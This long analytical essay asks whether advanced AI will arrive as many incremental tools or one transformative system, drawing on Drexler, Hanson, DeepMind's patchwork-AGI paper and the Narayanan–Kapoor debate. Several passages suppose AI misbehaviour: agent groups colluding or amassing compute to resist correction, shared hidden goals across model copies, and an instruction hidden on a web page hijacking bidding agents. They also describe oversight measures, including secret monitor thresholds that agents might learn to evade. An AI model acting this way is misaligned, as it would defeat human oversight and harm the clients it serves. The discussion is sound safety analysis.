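# Many Incremental AI Technologies or One Transformative System: How the Risks and the Regulation Differ

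## What the contrast between incremental and transformative AI means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software for work that would otherwise take human intelligence, such as writing a report or finding a tumour in a scan. A government preparing for its effects has to decide whether to expect thousands of modest advances or one system so capable that it changes everything else. Each modest advance would change a single activity a little, for example by improving translation, speeding up the drafting of contracts or catching more cancers. A government that expects these will fund sector regulators, retraining and resilience (a society's capacity to absorb harm, keep working and recover). If it expects one overwhelming system instead, it will want to know who can build that system and whether anyone could stop it.

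An *incremental AI technology* is an AI product, method or AI-enabled advance that changes one activity by a limited amount, and its effect adds to those of many others. A *transformative system* is a single AI system whose abilities would by themselves change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People tend to underestimate that scale. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser explained that the grant-maker had found most readers misunderstood the phrase, partly because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars.

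Both expectations have serious defenders. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can stay in control of it. According to *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, leading laboratories and researchers are converging on the prediction that AI may match or exceed human thinking in virtually every domain within about a decade, and that intelligence would then become abundant and easy to reproduce.

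Each of these views combines claims about how many AI systems matter, how fast their effects arrive, how large the total effect is, and how many people control the systems. Some of these claims can be true even if others are false.

### Four questions inside one contrast

Transformative AI could be one system or many. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, defined it as AI that replaces humans in at least half of all economically useful work. Ten thousand narrow programs, each with its own task, could together meet that definition, and so could one broadly capable program. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) also allow for either route to a change as large as the industrial revolution. They found no consensus that any single technology, even the steam engine, had ever produced such a change alone.

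How fast AI causes a change is a separate question from whether the AI is transformative. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and rebounded within minutes, and automated trading programs, none of them a transformative system, probably played a part. A sudden change can also be limited to one activity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that new models abruptly raised the number of security flaws found in some critical software by over 1000%.

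A change can be broad without being extreme, so its size needs careful definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone start from changes that are "practically irreversible", meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo them, and sort these into three levels. Narrowly transformative AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI would change most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would also alter the long-run measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. A single transformative system belongs at the radical level, and so do many lesser programs that together have the same effect.

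Control concerns who decides what a system does, who may use it and when it stops. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at up to hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few firms can afford that, and those few gain a great deal of power over how AI develops. They would have this power even if AI only brought incremental improvements, such as better office software.

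### Models, products and agents

The number of AI systems depends on what one counts. An AI *model* is a program, usually one that has learned from data, that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer or a photograph into a label. People usually use a model as part of a larger system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Another company can then build its own product on top, such as a customer-service chatbot, without training a model.

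An *agent* is an AI system that makes plans and acts on them. It can create files, take actions on the web or hand tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. The same model can be used in both an agent and a chatbot that only answers questions. Much of the difference between the two lies in the software around the model, which developers call scaffolding.

A *frontier model* is a general AI model at or near the highest level of ability available at the time. The models that qualify change as AI improves, so a frontier model from last year may be a cheap component this year.

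### Invention, innovation and diffusion

How fast AI arrives depends on which events count as the start and the end of its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates several stages. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and produces text. *Innovation* is the development of products that use those methods. *Adoption* is one person or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the social process by which people and organisations take up a technology and reorganise around it.

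Suppose a laboratory trains a language model that can read contracts, which is the invention stage. A start-up then turns the model into a review tool for lawyers, and a law firm buys a licence, but diffusion has barely begun. It continues as firms change how they train junior lawyers and bill clients, and as courts decide who is responsible for a clause the software missed. The laboratory could finish its work in a year, while the profession could take twenty years to adapt. People disagree about whether AI will spread this slowly.

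Economists use the term *general-purpose technologies* for technologies, such as electricity, that improve over time and find uses across most of the economy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who set out the idea in *General Purpose Technologies “Engines of Growth?”*, stressed that a general-purpose technology also makes research in other industries more productive, so each improvement in it prompts inventions elsewhere. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) caution in *General Purpose Technologies* that most technologies have all of these traits to some degree, so the category has no sharp boundary.

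### Strong AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues define it as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, while Bengio, Clare and colleagues require it to equal or surpass humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The difference could matter a great deal, because if people still have to do a tenth of the work, that tenth can delay the rest.

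*Strong AGI* is a stricter term, and opponents in the debate have agreed on its meaning. Narayanan and Kapoor adopted it with contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025. They defined it as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, including learning and acting on its own, faster and more cheaply. Both camps accept that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They disagree about how it could be reached. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI of any kind as a joint property of a system and its environment, so they think no laboratory could produce it without a long period of feedback from the real world.

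*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. *Recursive self-improvement* is one proposed way to reach it: AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better, and so on. If each round yields a large enough gain, the result is an *intelligence explosion*, but the process slows down if the gains shrink or each round has to wait for new chips or data.

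"AGI" and "superintelligence" describe a system's abilities, but LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out that "transformative" describes effects on the world. A superintelligent system would therefore not be transformative if it never left a locked laboratory and nobody used its ideas.

### Three cases

The four questions have a different set of answers for electricity, for a language model that many companies share, and for a hypothetical system that takes over AI research.

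| Case | How many systems | How fast | How large | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | One technology, countless devices | Decades | Very large | Many utilities, manufacturers and users |
| One language model behind thousands of products | One model, thousands of products | Quick to release, slower to change how people work | Small per product, uncertain in total | One developer, unless it publishes the model |
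| A system that automates AI research within months | One system, perhaps in many copies | Months in the laboratory, unknown outside it | Possibly extreme | Very few people |

Electricity transformed the economy over several decades, though almost every step was incremental. Thomas Edison's company opened a large central power station in New York in 1882. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the electrical era to 1894, when electricity supplied about one percent of the horsepower in the median US manufacturing industry, and they find that adoption levelled off only around 1929, when nearly 70 percent of US households had a connection. Productivity growth fell as the technology came in and began to rise only after 1915. Textile mills, for example, at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor that turned the same shafts. The large gains came later, when owners gave machines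 their own motors, laid out the factory around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

The shared language model is harder to classify as incremental or transformative, and it is the case closest to present practice. Thousands of modest tools, such as a tutor, a claims assistant and a program that summarises medical notes, may run on the same model. An official could correctly count thousands of technologies by inspecting the products, or one by inspecting the model. A fault in that model reaches every product at the same time. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with financial regulation in the United Kingdom, compares the result to a monoculture, in which firms create a common weakness even though each makes a reasonable choice of supplier. It is hard to judge how bad such a failure would be. The *International AI Safety Report* found little research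 on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI.

Control of a shared model can also change suddenly. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can alter, restrict or withdraw it. If the developer releases an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download the numerical values that determine how the model works, users can modify it as they please and nobody can recall the copies. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report estimates that open-weight models trail the most advanced models by 3 to 12 months. A capability that a handful of firms control today may therefore be available to very many people within a year, without any change in the model's abilities.

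The last case is a system that could do all the work of its company's AI researchers and, within months, produce far more capable successors. No such system exists, but OpenAI and Anthropic are explicitly planning to automate AI research, according to the joint essay in Asterisk. By July 2026, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, developers were using AI to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work. This case comes nearest to the transformative pole, mostly because a few people inside one company would control the system, possibly without the public's knowledge. Both camps in the joint essay thought that secret progress of this kind could be catastrophic.

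*AI 2027* predicts that automated research will bring rapid gains in capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the loop of AI improving AI to run into outside limits such as a lack of real-world data. Even if the gains came within months, a new drug would still need trials in patients, and a new kind of factory would still need land, machines and permits, unless the system found ways around these delays that nobody has thought of yet.

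### Harm without a transformative system, transformation without a sudden break

Incremental technologies can do serious damage. The medical software company Epic offered hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One cause was that it had learned to rely on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use to a doctor who has not yet spotted the infection.

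Other harms come from products that work much as their makers intended. Chatbots have played a part in suicides, sometimes by affirming a vulnerable person's harmful beliefs and plans, and people increasingly use image tools to make fake nude pictures of others without their consent. These harms are hard to foresee from the technology alone. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, note that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted wave of AI manipulation in elections did not happen. They insist that they never meant "normal" to suggest mundane or predictable. Harms of this kind may also add up. Some researchers distinguish the decisive risk of one abrupt catastrophe from an accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an ordinary shock brings it down.

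A transformation does not have to be quick either. The industrial revolution, the standard comparison for transformative AI, took about 100 years in Britain, from the mid-eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century. Open Philanthropy forecast at least a 10 percent chance that someone would develop transformative AI by 2036, but Muehlhauser added in a footnote that the full impact might by then be only more or less "locked in", with most of it still to come. If that is right, a government's economic statistics might look quite ordinary in the years when it could still change the outcome.

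## Whether advanced AI will be many systems or one

Researchers have usually pictured superintelligence as a single agent with its own goals that improves itself until nobody can stop it. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a detailed alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In this model, AI comes to do everything people can do, and eventually more, but its abilities are spread across many services, such as translation, aircraft design and software testing, and no single program needs to have them all.

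### How services could add up to general ability

Drexler starts from the claim that people can give AI bounded tasks, which have a limited scope and a definite end. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and a far more capable translator would not need one either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any long-term goal will do better if it keeps running, gathers resources and becomes smarter, so very different goals could lead to the same dangerous behaviour. Drexler accepts this argument, known as instrumental convergence, for open-ended goals that concern the future. But a system that has to translate a page by noon gains nothing from gathering resources it could only use later. Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Drexler points out that if this is true, a superintelligent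 system can have a very small goal.

The argument also depends on learning being separable from performing. People learn while they work, but AI developers can separate the two. A fleet of self-driving cars can send data from its driving to a central laboratory, which trains a new version of the driving program, tests it and installs it in every car. The program stays fixed between updates, so each car runs the version that passed the tests. Separate systems can therefore do the driving and the training, and the driving program does not need any ability to develop AI.

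Drexler uses "general intelligence" to mean an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. A collection of services has that ability if it can develop new services. Suppose a hospital wants a program to schedule its operating theatres and none exists. One service could ask the staff what they need, and others could propose designs, write the program, search it for flaws and monitor it in use. Each job ends when the work is done. If people apply the same process to AI research, AI improves AI without any program rewriting itself.

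All this gives good reason to think that general ability does not require an all-purpose agent, but much less reason to think that nobody will build one. Drexler thought somebody probably would, unless others actively prevented it, because advanced services would make the job easier. Drexler also saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. One example in Drexler's report is a system with internet access and instructions to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. Such a system might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

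### Lumpy innovation and lumpy tasks

The economist Robin Hanson had long doubted that one AI system would suddenly take over the world, but for a different reason than Drexler. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson's response to Drexler, describes two conditions that could produce a single dominant system. Innovation is lumpy if progress comes in a few big jumps, so that one team can leave everybody else behind. Tasks are lumpy if it is inefficient to split the work among separate providers. Hanson had argued that innovation is rarely that lumpy, and Drexler argues that tasks are not very lumpy either.

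Whether AI advances suddenly or gradually does not determine how many systems there will be. The owner of a single breakthrough might rent it out as thousands of small services. Decades of steady progress might also end in one huge system, if breaking it up would waste too much effort.

Hanson compares the second possibility with the size of firms. Economists ask when a firm should make something itself and when it should buy it. A carmaker can buy tyres, because a contract can specify a tyre quite well, but it will probably design the car's body itself, because every change to the body affects the rest of the car. Firms grow when their work needs such close coordination, and otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry, and these monopolists to merge into a few giants. Most scholars today do not expect even unregulated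 firms to grow that large, and Hanson suspects that people who predict one giant AI are repeating an old mistake. If the worry is the size of AI firms, Hanson adds, governments should start with the rules that favour big firms, such as regulations with fixed compliance costs and taxes on trade between firms but not within them.

### Why one system might still win

Drexler's critics mostly accepted that a collection of services could work, but they doubted that it could compete with a single general agent. Hanson's essay quotes several of them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed to *end-to-end* training, in which a single network learns to go from raw input to final output without anyone designing the steps in between. In computer vision and language processing, networks trained this way had outperformed systems that people assembled from parts. Shah expected services to arrive first,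 but he thought a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build it.

In his 2019 report, Drexler asked what it would mean to train one system end to end on conversation, driving and AI research together, and argued that separate components could learn more. For example, a model trained only on roads would see few of the children chasing balls who are common in playgrounds. Language models have since shown what such training could mean, because one network that learns to predict text can converse, translate and write code. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years later, argues that the report neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses, and left the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task. A comment on the post goes further, describing a trend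 towards "one huge system that acts as a unified entity". The critics were right about training, and Drexler has conceded that language models weaken this part of the case, though not decisively.

Another objection is that many complex tasks do not break up into separable pieces. A critic whom Hanson quotes says that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make sure that it is safe, but that weaker services are harder to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. Peter McCluskey, who was mildly persuaded by Drexler, considered the example of curing cancer. Under Drexler's approach, people would divide the project into narrower goals and check that each was compatible with human welfare. McCluskey guessed that the checks would delay a cure by hours, or perhaps by months. Few people would give up safety to save a few hours, but a government or company in a race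 might well do it to save months.

Drexler's later reply, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, draws on human institutions. No one person understands or controls a whole Moon mission, yet the spacecraft arrives. Drexler proposes organising AI the same way. Competing models would suggest plans, people would choose among them with AI advice, specialised systems would carry out bounded jobs on fixed budgets, and others would monitor the results. Drexler expects little collusion among the systems, because many would have opposing roles as competitors, critics and monitors, and because their training would differ. General models can direct the specialists in this scheme, so that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role", as Drexler puts it in *Orchestrating Intelligence*.

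This is a good answer to the claim that big tasks cannot be split into smaller ones, since people have been splitting them for centuries. It answers the worry about competition less well, because a rival that skips the checks may finish first.

### General ability that nobody built

Drexler offered services as a safer route to general ability, but researchers at Google DeepMind see a danger in much the same route. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose the *patchwork AGI* hypothesis, that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, four agents produce a financial report. One coordinates the work, another finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. With enough agents of enough kinds, such a network might be able to do everything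 people do. It could arrive unnoticed, because no laboratory would have designed it or tested it as a whole.

They expect this for economic reasons. The best model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and specialised agents multiply to meet the demand. The easier it is to connect these agents, the more closely they will connect. Shared protocols make this easier by letting agents find and use one another's skills. If connecting agents becomes almost effortless, the network could become complex faster than anyone can build safeguards. The change could also be abrupt, since a better coordinating program might get far more out of agents that already exist. They propose detecting the change by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily with one another.

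Some of the evidence for the hypothesis quickly became outdated. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not handle software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. An agent that can do several days of skilled work has less need to work with other agents.

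But their account does expose a gap in Hanson's comparison with firms. AI agents can exchange information very quickly, and one coordinator can in principle deal with every agent directly, without layers of managers. If coordination costs are what limit the size of firms, groups of AI agents could grow much larger than any firm.

Groups of AI agents could do harm even if every agent in them seemed safe alone. Agents might collude or fail to coordinate, and with so many involved, it could be impossible to tell which was responsible. Pricing algorithms, for example, can learn to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market, without any secret agreement. A successful group might gather enough computing power to resist correction. Requiring human approval for important actions would help only while people could keep up with the requests.

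Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence:

- The agents would trade inside a sandbox, an environment with controlled connections to the internet, banks and infrastructure. Each agent would have an identity tied to its legal owner, and would put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work, which it would lose for malicious or negligent conduct. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity surged. An agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95 percent redundant would pay a high fee.
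- Before entering the market, every agent would have to meet minimum standards. It would need to resist manipulation, for instance, and have a reliable off switch that also stopped any work it had passed to others.
- Human overseers and monitoring software would watch the whole market. Some of their thresholds would be secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.
- Outside the market, courts could hold a group of agents liable much as they hold a company liable. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents, and regulators would stop any group from gathering too much computing power.

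Many of these measures do not yet exist in a usable form, and the authors acknowledge the difficulties. Every connection that makes the market useful can also let harm escape. Whoever runs the central controls could abuse them, and so could a patchwork AGI that took them over.

The layers protect well only if they tend to fail for different reasons, but the agents, the AI judges that check their work and the monitoring software might all run on the same model. Tomašev and colleagues count shared models as an advantage, because copies of one model should have fewer conflicting aims. That would help the copies work together, but it would also make them poor checks on one another.

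### A mathematical case for teams

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attempt something more ambitious, a proof that teams of agents are a better path to AGI than ever larger single models. They treat the world as a mixture of K kinds of task. A single model has one set of parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and must use it for all of them. If θₖ is the best setting for task k and θ is the compromise, the single model's average error exceeds that of a set of specialists by roughly

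½ Σ αₖ (θ − θₖ)ᵀ Hₖ (θ − θₖ)

Here αₖ is the share of task k in the mixture, and Hₖ measures how steeply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best setting. The paper calls this penalty the Average Trap. It is small for a few closely related tasks and grows as the tasks become more varied.

They then ask how quickly errors shrink as the number of training examples, N, increases. For the single model, the error falls in proportion to N^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the whole problem. For a team of K specialists, it falls in proportion to K × N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the hardest single task. If D is 20, d is 5 and there are ten specialists, then, leaving constants aside, the team makes about 1.26 times as many errors as the single model after a million examples. After a billion it makes only about 0.45 times as many, so splitting the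 work reduces errors only when there is plenty of data.

A team also needs a router, a program that sends each task to the right specialist, and the router makes more mistakes as the number of specialists grows. Liao and colleagues conclude that there is an ideal team size that balances specialisation against routing mistakes. Their formula does not quite support this, because the term they describe as falling with more specialists actually rises if the hardest task stays equally complex. The term can fall only if finer division also makes that task simpler, which is plausible but needs a separate argument.

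The proof assumes that tasks divide cleanly and overlap little, that the router is nearly perfect, and that each specialist's error has a simple bowl shape near its minimum. The paper argues that the advantage shrinks gradually if tasks overlap. More seriously, the comparison gives the team the correct division of tasks in advance, while the single model has to learn as if the problem had no structure. But large networks can discover some structure themselves. Drexler's report describes a translation network with thousands of small sub-networks, which came to specialise in different aspects of language during training without anyone assigning them.

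In the proof, each agent also has its own parameters. Copies of one general model with different instructions all contain the same compromise, so a team of them does not escape the Average Trap. The team may still gain from working in parallel or checking its own work, but nothing in the proof implies that those gains would be exponential.

The rest of the paper deals with agents that pass work to one another. The chances of success at each step multiply, so a chain of ten steps that each succeed 95 percent of the time succeeds only about 60 percent of the time. The paper therefore recommends critics and votes to catch errors before they spread. It acknowledges that many existing multi-agent systems fail, and blames badly designed connections between agents. That may be right, but the theory becomes hard to test if every failed team counts as badly designed.

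### One model, many workers

In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. Many other firms build products on these models. A single model often runs as a large team of agents, with one copy planning and others carrying out parts of the plan.

The critics were largely right about how developers would make AI, although Drexler was largely right about how people would use it. Developers have found it efficient to teach many tasks to one model and then divide the work among many copies of it. In Hanson's terms, learning is lumpy and performing is much less so. Drexler's distinction between learning and performing explains how both sides can be right. Training a leading model is very expensive, while another copy needs only the computers to run it.

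The market fits the patchwork hypothesis less well. Teams of agents are common, as Tomašev and colleagues expected, but much of their specialisation comes from the instructions and tools around a general model rather than from separately developed models. They describe an open economy, in which agents with many different owners hire one another, as a future possibility. Three companies are competing near the top, which suggests that no innovation so far has been big enough to leave the others behind. That could change if one of them automated its research first.

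### A thousand copies, a thousand rivals

Suppose a thousand rival haulage companies each use an AI agent to bid for freight contracts, and all the agents are copies of one developer's model. Each copy has its own company's instructions and cost figures, and access to that company's accounts. Each company wants its own agent to win.

In their design, the thousand agents are very nearly one system. They are copies with the same parameters, so anybody who tests the model learns something about all of them, but not everything, because the clients' instructions and tools differ and some clients may have paid for extra training. There is no exact point at which a modified copy becomes a different model.

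The agents look like a thousand systems when judged by their goals, as long as each one tries to win for its own client. An investigator could check this by giving two copies opposed instructions and seeing whether either holds back. Even if neither does, the copies will tend to reason alike, and they might all settle on the same high price without exchanging a message. Their customers would then pay what a cartel charges, although no agent had the goal of forming one. It would be worse if training had given the model a hidden goal that its developer never intended, because every copy would share that goal while working for competing clients. Drexler's defence against collusion relies on different training as well as opposed roles, and these agents have only the opposed roles.

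Judged by ownership, the agents could count as many systems or as one. Each haulage company controls its agent's instructions and would probably have to answer for a fraudulent bid. But the developer can change all the agents overnight, unless the model is open-weight and the companies run their own copies. A register that tied each agent to its legal owner, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend, would list a thousand owners. Officials would not see the common supplier unless the register also recorded which model each agent used.

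Whether the agents fail as one system depends on where the fault is. A wrong fuel price in one company's files harms only that company. If the fault is in the shared model, a thousand copies may give far less protection than a thousand independent systems would. Someone could hide an instruction on a website that lists freight jobs, and every copy that read the page might follow it. A company could hire a second agent to check the first, but this would help little if the second was another copy. The developer could repair all thousand agents with a single update, but it could also withdraw the model and immediately leave all thousand companies without a bidding agent.

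## Whether the effects of AI will come gradually or suddenly

An update to a shared model can reach a thousand companies overnight, but the companies may take years to change how they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a slow transformation largely because of that delay. Their argument has three main premises: AI affects society only when people use it, organisations have to change before they can use it well, and concern for safety slows its use where mistakes would do the most harm. The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The group agrees that many institutions will move slowly, but doubts that this will slow AI's effects very much.

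### Effects come from use

An AI model cannot cure patients or eliminate jobs until people use it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that social change could be slow even if AI research became arbitrarily fast. They also regard test scores as weak evidence of usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the US bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well, and gives little weight to the judgement needed to prepare a legal filing.

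Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on use are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but most of them used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours and added an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points to labour productivity. In their 2025 guide, they added that on any given day fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose a "thinking" model, which works through a problem before answering, almost a year after OpenAI first released one.

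The AI Futures Project considers hours of use a poor measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a formula for tariffs from a chatbot in one session. (News outlets suggested in April 2025 that US officials had done this, but the government denied it.) The group's forecast depends mostly on use by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory can use a new model as soon as it works. Its staff are experts, few regulations apply, and the model can help them build the next one.

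The premise still holds despite this reply, because a laboratory that uses AI for research is one of AI's users. But the premise no longer implies much delay in AI research, where AI could speed up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor also left military AI out of their essay, saying it needed a separate analysis, so the essay does not answer the claim about armed forces.

### Organisations change slowly

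The main precedent for gradual effects is electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Paul David's finding that factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from it, because industries had to experiment with new ways of working. AI may need similar experiments, partly because much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so a model cannot learn it by reading. Some institutions hardly adapt at all. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

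Software engineers adopted AI early, and their work shows one way its effects can be delayed. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. Narayanan estimates that writing code was only about a third of the work before AI. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would be done 1.5 times as fast.

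Individuals, however, do not have to wait for their institutions. A hospital needs contracts, technicians and training before it can use a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can simply ask a chatbot what is missing from a treatment plan. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. On this view, AI spreads unusually fast because it is general and somewhat humanlike, so a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal.

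Narayanan and Kapoor read such surveys differently. They point to one by the American Medical Association in which most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The difference between 12 and 76 percent probably has a lot to do with what each survey counted as a clinical use. Neither number measures how often the chatbot changed the treatment.

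I don't expect personal use alone to produce the largest gains. A doctor who consults a chatbot between patients is a little like the mill owner who attached an electric motor to the old shafts. The chatbot helps, but the hospital runs as before. Unlike the motor, though, AI may be able to help redesign the workplace.

### Dangerous uses wait for evidence of safety

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 ways organisations use predictions about individuals to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend or that a parent will mistreat a child. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. The failure of Epic's sepsis tool suggests that organisations might be right to be cautious about more complex models.

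Learning safely also takes time. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours, since losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but over more than two decades, because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed.

According to the AI Futures Project, all this describes the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. In July 2025, the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, and then millions of people went back to asking it factual questions. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the real obstacle to automating driving may be how much data today's AI needs, and that amount could fall.

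The Grok case is good evidence about products that can launch without a licence, but much weaker evidence about products that need one. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the self-driving industry, whereas Cruise moved faster and lost its licence. The point about data is stronger, but even if a car learned to drive in twenty hours, its maker would still have to show that it rarely kills anyone, which takes a great many miles of driving because deaths are rare.

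### A smooth curve can still be too fast

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment. It compares progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

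A measure called the *time horizon* shows how this could work. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by only about a fifth each month, but tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. From the 27 hours that public models had reached, it would rise to about seven working weeks after one year and more than a year of work after two.

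Suppose a legislature takes two years to write a law and bring it into force. If the trend held, by then AI could do tasks a hundred times as long as those the legislators had in mind. If the doubling time were two years instead, the tasks would be only twice as long. Progress is continuous in both cases, but a society can adapt to the slower progress and perhaps not to the faster, because it takes a more or less fixed time to respond.

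Steady improvement can also produce a sudden change in use. Raising an agent's reliability from 95 to 99 percent per step lifts its success rate on ten-step jobs from about 60 to about 90 percent. An employer that needs nine successes in ten would have no use for the agent for years, then would want it as soon as it reached that rate. If many employers have similar requirements and rent the same model, they could all start using it at about the same time.

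### What the two camps predicted together

The joint essay in Asterisk contains forecasts that both camps accepted in November 2025. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, including the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, but they would not be much surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and they expected the world early that year to look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.

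For the longer term, the three contributors from *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

The forecast about benchmarks has held up well so far. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

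The forecast about science has already failed, at least if mathematics counts. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In December, further papers showed an internal OpenAI model disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The word "independently" is open to dispute because people chose the October problems, but the model found the solutions.

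The evidence from biology is less clear. Anthropic announced in September that about 950 of its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in DNA databases. A researcher quoted in CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) called it essentially the same finding as a Copenhagen team's unpublished work, and suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

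Both camps therefore underestimated how soon AI could do original research, by more than two years in mathematics. This matters more for the AI Futures Project's argument, which depends on AI becoming good at research, than for Narayanan and Kapoor's, which was meant to hold however fast capabilities grow. Mathematics also has unusually few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, since a computer can check a proof and no clinical trials are needed.

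### Narayanan's exception

In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the diffusion framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He argued that even then, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work.

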